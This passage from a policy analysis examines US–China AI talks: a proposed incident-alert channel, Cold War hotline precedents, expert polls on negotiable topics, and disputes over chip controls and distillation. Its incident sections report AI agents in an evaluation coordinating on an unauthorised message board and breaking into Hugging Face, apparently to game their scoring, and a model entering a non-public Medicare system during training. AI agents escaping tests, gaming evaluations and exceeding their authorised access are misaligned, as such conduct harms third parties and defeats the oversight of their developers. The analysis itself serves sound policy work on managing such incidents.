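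It is unclear how much of this the governments will take up. After the Shenzhen summit, AsiaOne reported no comment from Bessent about an exchange on testing, but it did report him saying that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. That concern gives the United States a reason to want better Chinese testing, but calling the models dangerous is an awkward way to ask for it.

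The delegations may also lack the right people. Asia Society finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and that responsibility in China is similarly split among ministries and security agencies. Singer wants the US government to work closely with frontier developers, who know the models best, while staying alert to their commercial interests. For a first technical session, the Treasury would need at least people from CAISI and someone who has run a company's red team, and the Chinese side would need people from CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

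## How would the two governments warn each other of an AI incident?

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for AI incidents, which could happen long before the two countries agree on how to test a model. The channel is the only practical mechanism in their AI agreement, and the governments have published very little about how it would work.

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers the channel in one sentence, as does the American text. Neither text commits the governments to a telephone line, although a ChinaTechNews headline compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. A "communication channel" could be little more than a shared email address.

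Most of what is known comes from Bessent. In September he proposed a system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). By November he was describing a system that would cover different events, with either government quickly alerting the other to a serious incident involving its own models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

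A week after that speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview after the Shenzhen summit does not mention the channel. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was open.

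### Who would answer?

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help the two sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks they could set up such a channel without first trusting each other, as long as they accept that both are vulnerable.

Setting up contact points is harder than it looks. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but a finance ministry or a trade delegation doesn't normally monitor computer networks for intruders. Beijing is also 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so an alert sent at 2 p.m. in either capital arrives in the middle of the night in the other. Each side would need a duty office staffed around the clock by someone who understands AI agents and has the authority to wake a senior official.

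Fast warnings matter most when nuclear forces are involved. American and Chinese security experts in an unofficial dialogue warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals, listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, include setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, putting nuclear systems off limits, and keeping humans in control of consequential cyberattacks. In the worst cases, the last two would matter more than the hotline, since a few minutes hardly allows time to send a message, translate it and decide whether to believe it.

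Warnings about military incidents could go through existing channels. Lawfare argued for an AI hotline in 2024, using the example of an American autonomous system that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military might want to tell the Chinese military that the system's actions were unintended. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal by Godek and Elmgren published by IAPS, would adapt the existing defence telephone link and maritime talks for AI incidents in the physical world. A new body would handle other AI incidents, with separate groups for military and civilian matters.

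The planned memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces could cover such military incidents too. An AI agent out of control on a network could reach civilian and military machines within the same hour, so the offices handling the two routes would need a rule that whichever learns of an incident first tells the other.

### Which incidents would count?

Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for which incidents to report and no agreement on what to do when a report arrives. According to EconoTimes's summary of the argument, one side could therefore misread a technical event as an attack.

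Suppose an official in Beijing sees an American-made agent probing a Chinese power company's network, and Washington has sent no alert. The Americans may consider the matter too small to report, may not know about it, or may have ordered it. If the two governments had agreed to LaRoche's criteria, which would require them to report any such intrusion, the official could rule out the first, harmless explanation. The official still wouldn't know whether the Americans were unaware of the intrusion or had ordered it.

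Recent events show how hard it would be to write criteria for an alert. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's individual records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese agency, the incident would clearly have warranted an alert.

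In a second incident, which involved no intrusion, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship, according to a CNN report discussed in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026).

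Bessent's two descriptions of the channel would treat such events differently:

| Event | Could threaten national security (September) | Serious incident with the sender's own model (November) |
|---|---|---|
| An American model under test enters a Chinese government system | Probably | Yes |
| A false AI-written report leads US forces to prepare to stop a Chinese ship | Yes | Unclear, since the model only wrote a report |
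| Criminals use a modified Chinese open-weight model against an American hospital | Possibly | Unclear, since the Chinese developer no longer controls the copy |
| A third country's model starts gathering money and attacking infrastructure (a scenario from Lawfare) | Yes | No |

The September wording covers more of the dangerous cases, but it leaves each government to decide what threatens national security. The November wording makes it clearer who should send the alert, at least for closed models. A workable rule might combine them by requiring a government to report an event if its country's model caused it, or if the other government could reasonably mistake it for an attack.

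The channel should carry questions as well as alerts. In the case of the ship, the Americans could not have reported a mistake they hadn't noticed, but asking Beijing about the cargo might have helped, even if they had doubted the answer.

### What happens after an alert?

IAPS has favoured a "lightweight, but formalized" notification system, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The later design by Godek and Elmgren adds routine information sharing between incidents and a joint review after each one. Officials will get some alerts wrong, and the review lets them fix the rules before the next crisis.

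In the first hour, the receiver should confirm receipt of the message, and the sender should say when the next update will come. Both also need to know which defensive steps to expect, because a government that blocks foreign traffic or shuts down servers is probably protecting itself but could appear to be preparing a counterattack.

A government could order an attack and then send an alert blaming a runaway agent. The receiver would therefore want details it can check, such as the network addresses the agents are using and when the sender expects to shut them down. If the activity stops on time, the sender probably controls the machines, though this would not prove that the attack was an accident.

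### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

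The two governments had no channel for warning each other of AI incidents at the time. The target, Hugging Face, is not Chinese, but Chinese companies publish many of their open-weight models there, and developers in China and elsewhere build on them. If the agents had altered the model files, the damage could have spread to Chinese users within hours.

The best time for an alert was probably when OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible for the break-in but did not yet know where else they had gone. The agents' earlier use of the message board hardly warranted one, since that was still a failure inside one company's test, and a government that reported every such failure would soon teach the other to ignore its messages. The break-in was different because hundreds of agents were then acting on another company's systems against their developer's intentions. Waiting until OpenAI had found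 and stopped them all would have made the alert safer to write but much less useful.

A first message could have been short:

- **What happened:** AI agents from an American company left a test and broke into a platform that Chinese developers also use.
- **Who ordered it:** no part of the US government.
- **Current state:** the company is stopping the agents but has not confirmed that it has found them all.
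- **What to look for:** the network addresses the agents used and the times they were active.
- **Next contact:** a named duty officer, with an update in two hours.

The statement that nobody in government ordered the attack is the most valuable part, but officials would probably have found it hard to make so early. They would have had to rely on OpenAI's word before any outside investigation, and having to correct the statement the next day would have damaged trust in later alerts.

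They would have deliberately held back other facts. Describing how the agents got in would help defenders, but it would also give a rival a working attack if the flaw was still unfixed. The number of agents and the way they coordinated would reveal how capable OpenAI's models were. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Network addresses and times would fit his suggestion better than an account of the flaw.

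OpenAI would have had its own reasons for caution. In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A company that expects such a lawsuit will want its lawyers to review anything it tells a government, which would delay an alert.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team first tried to fight the attack with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The team then used an open-weight model from China. If an alert about the attack had left this out, an investigator who found traces of a Chinese model on Hugging Face's machines might have suspected China.

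### What happened to earlier hotlines?

Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) notes that China did not answer a call on the crisis line in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed US territory. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

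The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the closer precedent for AI. The United States urgently wanted to tell China that the bombing had been an accident, and in many AI incidents one government would have to tell the other the same thing. A written message to a duty office might work better than a call to a minister, because staff can receive it without first deciding whether their leaders want to talk.

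Zhao, an expert interviewed for *CATALINK China*, said that China typically prefers private, direct communication when it is genuinely worried about escalation. By that reasoning, Chinese leaders may have seen little danger in the balloon dispute and some advantage in showing their anger. They would have a much stronger reason to answer if an American AI agent were out of control in their power grid.

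The hotline between Washington and Moscow has a better record. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which urgent messages took hours to arrive. It carried text instead of speech, and operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft toward it. President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so they did not have to guess the purpose of an alarming movement.

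Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. They also had to report signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create such a risk. Negotiators could use much of this wording for AI. It covers events that nobody can yet explain, so a government doesn't have to wait for a full investigation before it reports one. The duty to report also depends on the risk of war instead of the amount of damage.

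In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, with yearly meetings between their navies. Godek and Elmgren, who take the US–China maritime talks as a model, find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit.

*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) examines the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, created by a 1987 agreement, as a model for the AI channel. The centres are open around the clock and exchange short, formatted notifications, mostly about arms control. Al-Sayed thinks designing similar forms for AI could push governments to settle technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided. Routine notifications also keep the centres' operators in practice. An AI channel reserved for emergencies might go unused for years, so it would need test messages and regular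 exercises.

These arrangements gave both sides practice in reporting to an enemy, which the United States and China mostly lack, though nobody can show that the arrangements prevented a war. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an AI notification system is an easily achievable confidence-building measure. For him the question is whether the two governments will use it effectively.

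### The companies see it first

Companies own frontier models, so a government may not be the first to know of an AI incident, as it usually is when one of its nuclear weapons goes missing. Al-Sayed points out that some of the recent intrusions became known only because the companies reported them, and argues that copying the nuclear centres would be pointless without regulation that holds AI companies to account.

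Even a poorly informed American duty office could receive a question from Beijing and pass it to OpenAI, but it could not send an alert about an incident it had never heard of. American law does little to keep such an office informed. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state agency. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese regulators have more power to demand information, though a company that depends on their goodwill to launch its next product may be tempted to hide an accident.

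The companies say they want to share more. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called for secure channels between governments and operators of critical infrastructure. At the Security Council in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast, shared incident reporting. Roytburg reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, then adding ways to verify them, and only then creating a global alert system. The two governments have instead begun with alerts, which makes sense if Sun is right that they can open a channel before they trust each other.

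Godek and Elmgren would give company representatives seats in the working groups. That would help with definitions, but in an emergency the duty office would mainly need a telephone number at each frontier developer and a rule that the developer calls within about an hour, without waiting for its lawyers to finish their review. The two governments could test this by rehearsing the Hugging Face case. Enough facts are public for US officials to write the alert they would have sent in July, and for Chinese officials to say whether they would have believed it.

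## Which topics do experienced negotiators think could succeed?

Earlier in September 2026, before Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel published a poll on which AI topics the US and Chinese governments could usefully discuss. Kimmel questioned thirteen people, seven of them former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues about it.

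Each person rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that talks between the governments could lead to meaningful progress. They also rated each topic's value, meaning its importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials put only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility, which presumably means an average above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those topics were nuclear risk and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

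Kimmel took some of his topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, who had recommended discussing compute thresholds, registration and dangerous-capability evaluations. If his topics included those three, the former officials gave none of them a better than even chance of success.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

1. The risk that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
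2. Biosecurity controls on models, meaning safeguards against their use to create or spread dangerous organisms.
3. Risks specific to non-state actors.
4. Nuclear risk.

This list omits software repair, which the former officials thought feasible, and includes the first three topics, though the same officials gave none of them better than even odds. Those three topics must have scored well on value, with the AI safety group, or both. The poll is therefore weak evidence that negotiators expect talks on biological weapons to succeed. It better supports the view that the subject is important enough to attempt talks despite poor odds.

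Thirteen people is also a very small sample. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, which could easily move a topic above the 50 percent line. Kimmel found the former officials through his own contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so the participants may share some of his outlook.

The two groups' careers probably explain much of the difference in their views. The former officials remember dialogues that collapsed in a political crisis, while people who take part in Track II talks on AI presumably believe such talks can work. The officials may know more about how talks with China fail but less about what AI can now do.

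A bigger problem is that Kimmel reports no Chinese officials among his respondents. Feasibility depends on what both governments would accept, and the former officials could judge what China would accept only from their experience of negotiating with it.

Talks can also succeed without producing an agreement. Former US officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. By that measure almost any topic could succeed, but China would also learn about the United States, and delegates who know this will say less.

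### The case for starting with non-state actors

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), makes the fullest Chinese case for cooperation. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) sorts the risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks to society. Xiao considers non-state misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and would start with cyberattacks and biology. Her choice is close to that of Kimmel's respondents, and because she is a Chinese expert, this is more informative than a similar result from another American poll.

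In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in a Track II dialogue, Zheng Lefeng argues that cooperation on these risks would restrict what third parties can get from AI without requiring either country to limit its own development. The two sides would therefore avoid an argument over which gives up more.

Each country's safeguards also depend partly on the other's. If American models refuse to help with a pathogen but a Chinese model of similar ability complies, an attacker will use the Chinese one. In the same collection, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes common guidelines on what models should refuse to do.

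US and Chinese interests probably align better on biological threats than on cyberattacks. A pathogen released in one country can reach the other within days, and neither government could count on keeping it out. But both governments conduct cyber operations, and a hacker who looks like a criminal may be working for a state. Qi Haotian, another of the Chinese essayists, warns that state and non-state actors overlap because they share models, cloud services and talent. If the two countries agreed to act against non-state hacking, each would suspect the other of exempting hackers friendly to it.

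In Tsinghua CISS's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a Chinese-language report on non-state misuse of AI, Xiao describes a broad international view that cyberattacks and disinformation are near-term risks, while misuse for weapons of mass destruction is less likely but would be extremely harmful. She cites a RAND study in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Someone would still have to do the laboratory work, but she is concerned that models lower the knowledge barrier.

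American and Chinese participants may have different reasons for choosing this topic. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. If so, China's interest could fade as its models catch up. By October the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind on benchmark scores, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Xiao's argument doesn't depend on who is ahead, because a stronger Chinese model would also be more useful to a terrorist.

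Chan also suggests that the two sides share information about people who try to misuse models, including their prompts, their likely aims and possibly their identities. Sharing identities would be difficult because an American company would hesitate to name its users to a government that treats some peaceful activists as security threats, and a Chinese company would have its own reasons not to give names to the US government. Describing an attacker's methods without naming anyone would avoid most of this difficulty, but describing a method that worked could help other attackers.

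### Nuclear risk and software repair

Brookings and CISS have run the Track II dialogue behind these essays since October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. In spring 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that participants agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle that November. This doesn't prove that the dialogue caused their statement, but officials had a text that experts from both countries had already found acceptable.

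MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, so the negotiators only had to decide when and where to say so. A former official who rates nuclear risk as a feasible topic may be thinking of another statement like this one, which would be much less valuable than an agreement about how the armed forces use AI.

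In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS suggests two ways to build on the principle. One is to ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, or to apply it to other strategic weapons. The other is to examine nuclear decisions step by step and identify where AI could do harm. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

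Widening the principle to more countries would be fairly easy. The step-by-step analysis would do more to prevent a disaster, because an AI system that wrongly reports incoming missiles can mislead a president who still makes the final decision. But officials could not do much of this analysis without describing their own warning and command systems, and Sun himself expects little openness about nuclear weapons in the near term.

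Software repair seems easier in principle because companies in both countries rely on much of the same open-source code, a fix helps everyone who installs it, and either side can inspect the fix. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help but notes that the repair work requires close cooperation. Each side would have to trust the other with a list of weaknesses, since whoever finds a flaw can exploit it until others install the fix.

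The most prominent American effort so far, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, has left China out. Anthropic set it up when it restricted its Mythos model, to help organisations strengthen their systems against the attacks such a model makes possible. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The former officials may have been too hopeful about this topic. A more modest version would need less trust. Each side would report flaws to the software's maintainers and tell the other side once a fix is ready.

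### Easy topics and important ones

Proposals made around the 2026 summits differ less over topics than over what the governments should do about them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges on equal terms and says China would not accept a framework that Washington defines alone, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The most ambitious proposal comes from the Center for American Progress, which asks the two governments to discuss slowing development of the most advanced models in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

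| Proposal | Main risks | What the governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Chan (May) | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Adopt nonbinding guidelines, share limited information about misuse, open a hotline |
| Cai Cuihong (May) | Cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, AI in nuclear command | Exchange incident reports and testing methods |
| MacCarthy and Schonander (July) | Cyberattacks, weapons, reliability failures | Exchange methods without negotiating |
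| Xiao Qian (September) | Non-state misuse, starting with cyberattacks and biology | List protected infrastructure and unacceptable cyber activities, set up a technical working group |
| Center for American Progress (September) | Loss of control | Define a "genuine security threat", publish research on controlling AI, discuss pacing |

Xiao calls systemic risks, such as harm to children and job losses, probably the least politically sensitive topic, but she would not start with them. Officials could compare rules for children's chatbots without revealing military or commercial secrets. This would be worth doing for the children's sake, and it might get the delegations used to working together. But it would do almost nothing to prevent a biological attack, and two governments that wanted to look cooperative could spend years on it.

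Pacing, by contrast, might be worth more than anything else in the table if developers are close to losing control of their models, because it would allow extra time to study them. But each government fears that the other would carry on. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The leaders agreed to a channel and another round of talks later that month, both of which resemble items in the Center's proposal, but their published texts didn't mention pacing.

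In late August, Chinese state television published a post asking the United States, as a condition for the talks, to separate real security threats from technological competition. This condition helps explain why experienced negotiators see weapons misuse as a promising topic. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen is plainly a security threat, whereas a very capable Chinese model or a large Chinese data centre could be either, depending on who is judging.

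Experienced people mostly favor modest forms of cooperation. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily. He cited different views of the risks and a lack of data, and preferred standards, principles and guidelines. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called for technical exchanges on loss of control that would not require either side to accept limits.

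Sheehan's idea may be the best compromise between feasibility and value. It addresses the danger that motivates the call for pacing but requires only knowledge that each side could use on its own models. It would not slow either side down, so it would help little if the main problem turned out to be a lack of time.

Preparation can matter as much as the topic. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, director of the Brookings China centre, calls the 2024 official talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Track II dialogue, says in the same piece that Chinese participants share the worry about bioterrorism, but he doubts that Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive. Working-level officials might find it easier. Kimmel proposes a working group on one or two subjects that starts with information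 that is easy to share. He also suggests that Washington invite public comments on the agenda, as it did for a planned US–China Board of Trade, because much of the expertise is in companies and universities.

### What thresholds, registers and tests could add

Of the three governance practices, testing would help the leading topics most. A government can't sensibly decide which models need biosecurity controls until someone has measured how much each one helps with biological weapons. In the CISS report, Xiao proposes that developers base release decisions on such tests. They could release general reasoning or programming abilities openly but restrict models shown to help with weapons of mass destruction. Before publishing a model's weights, a company would test how non-experts might misuse it and bring in outside specialists. The proposal is notable coming from a Chinese scholar because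 Chinese companies release so many open-weight models.

Suppose each country tested whether its own frontier models could help with biological weapons and kept the test questions secret. The two governments could then limit their discussion to what should happen when a model fails, such as stronger safeguards for a closed model or a delay for an open-weight one. If both adopted similar responses, an attacker would gain less by switching between American and Chinese models.

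MacCarthy and Schonander would probably object to a rule on open-weight releases, because China could see it as an attempt to hold back its companies. The governments could start by telling each other what they already do after a bad test result. The American account would have a large gap, because the voluntary testing scheme that Trump ordered in June exempts Chinese open-weight models, according to the Center for American Progress.

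Compute thresholds could help decide which models to test, but the usual ones are poorly suited to biological models. According to Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23 percent of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse. Such specialised tools usually need much less training compute than a general-purpose frontier model, so a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would miss most or all of them. Biologists and engineers from the two countries could usefully discuss whether the 2023 US executive order set its separate, lower threshold for biological models at the right level, and whether a list of dangerous functions would work better than any compute threshold.

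An agreed compute threshold might also help cloud companies decide when to check a customer's background. Sun Chenghao suggests in the CISS report that they do this for customers who train large models. The checks could expose a front company renting thousands of chips, but they would rarely catch a small terrorist group, which would more likely download an existing model and fine-tune it with far less compute.

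Registration has a smaller role. If Chinese police found a group using an American model to plan an attack, a register with an emergency contact would help officials reach the developer quickly. The register could also record if and when the developer had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons, but omit the results so that a foreign government wouldn't learn what the model could do.

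None of the three practices would do much to reduce nuclear risk. Armed forces are unlikely to enter their command systems in a civilian register, and the amount of computing used to build a warning system doesn't show whether a commander will trust a false alarm. Sun's step-by-step analysis would be more useful. Retired officers from both countries could begin it in a Track II dialogue, using an invented command system so nobody has to describe a real one.

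## What stands in the way of cooperation?

The former officials in Kimmel's poll gave ten of the twelve topics an even chance at best, and events in the autumn of 2026 help explain their pessimism. Within about ten weeks, the United States accused six leading Chinese AI companies of copying American models, agreed to a dialogue with China on AI risks, and tightened controls on the chips those companies use.

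### Chips

American export controls made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best AI chips, so many rented time on them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November, as Trump set off for the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence to supply large amounts of computing power from these chips to a company headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

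Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the US chip curbs "economic coercion" that ran counter to what the two countries had agreed (Deccan Chronicle, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026). He also accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule and called China "our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

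The timing of the chip curbs may have had little to do with the AI talks. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before a meeting, but it adds that the Commerce Department was under pressure for failing to stop chip smuggling.

US chip controls seem to be working, at least in the short term. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese negotiators therefore enter talks on shared risks knowing that the US is slowing China's best companies.

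The rule also contains a compute threshold of its own. A licence is necessary above 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 16,000, and

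$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750\ \text{chips}.$$

At 40 percent of capacity, 750 such chips would need about four months to train DeepSeek-V3 and more than ten years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP. The export threshold thus affects far smaller projects than the American safety thresholds do. It also applies only to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, whereas California's threshold applies to any developer. If an American delegate proposes to discuss compute thresholds, a Chinese delegate has good reason to ask whether that means safety thresholds or export thresholds.

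One response is to keep chip controls out of the safety dialogue. The two sides did so at the AI talks in New York in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kimmel likewise wants disputes over export controls to stay in the economic channels that already handle them. But the AI dialogue is now part of an economic channel. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), so Bessent leads both the American side of the dialogue and a department that helped write the restriction. Bessent could warn He Lifeng before the next control, so that it at least does not come as a surprise.

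### Distillation

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use and "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the unauthorised access and the copying of restricted capabilities, which they describe as the core of the companies' strategy.

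China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as common practice, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly". The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against the companies, but said it was still willing to hold talks on AI.

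The ministry mostly argued that distillation is normal, rather than denying that the companies do it. The Foreign Ministry instead credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). That explanation is hard to reconcile with the argument that distillation is normal.

Other evidence suggests that the outputs of American models do matter to Chinese developers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using these outputs for training, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, one of The Business Times' sources said.

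The agencies make a weaker claim about the Chinese government, that it was likely aware of the practice, not that it ordered it. They also appear to have some dates wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates. The apparent mistake doesn't refute the general charge, but Chinese officials can easily use it to dispute the charge.

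The dispute has not stopped the talks so far. The New York session took place less than two weeks after the accusation. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that later meetings could address distillation once the two sides trust each other more. The US and China would probably do better to treat distillation as a commercial dispute about access and payment, because a safety dialogue cannot settle who copied what.

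It could still get in the way of testing. The three agencies advise American companies to watch for unusual accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A Chinese institute testing a closed American model would send it thousands of automated questions, which might look much like distillation. The company could then block the institute or, worse, give it deliberately poor answers that made the model seem less dangerous than it is. Testers would need an agreed way to identify themselves.

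### Is safety a way to hold China back?

After the Geneva talks, Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu argued in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (2024) that Washington could not expect trust if it was "engaging in dialogue while simultaneously engaging in suppression". According to Kimmel, Chinese state media have since accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Lim and Kok report that Beijing takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

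Americans have given the Chinese some grounds for this suspicion. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the restrictions in its November rule by the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, two of the risks that the dialogue is supposed to reduce. The rule's stated purpose is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models with American chips, and a company that adopted every safety practice American experts recommend would still have no assurance of getting more chips.

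The case for slowing down has the same difficulty. Lim and Kok report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in a September essay calling for a safety slowdown, wrote that it would be very dangerous for everyone, including Americans, if China moved ahead in AI. Amodei can sincerely believe both that AI is moving too fast and that America must stay ahead, but a Chinese reader will notice that a slowdown that kept the current ranking would leave China second.

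The best answer to the suspicion is that China has adopted some of these ideas on its own. TC260, for example, made preventing loss of control a governing principle in its 2025 framework. The two governments could also ask whether the country proposing each measure would accept it if the other country were ahead. Both would probably accept a duty to report an escaped AI agent, but the United States would be very unlikely to accept a shared limit on compute if China had more chips.

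The bureau will review licence applications case by case, and could in principle give weight to an applicant's safety record. Moolenaar and his colleagues would surely object, and the Chinese government might see this as foreign inspection, but it would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to do safety testing.

### Trump and Xi on global rules

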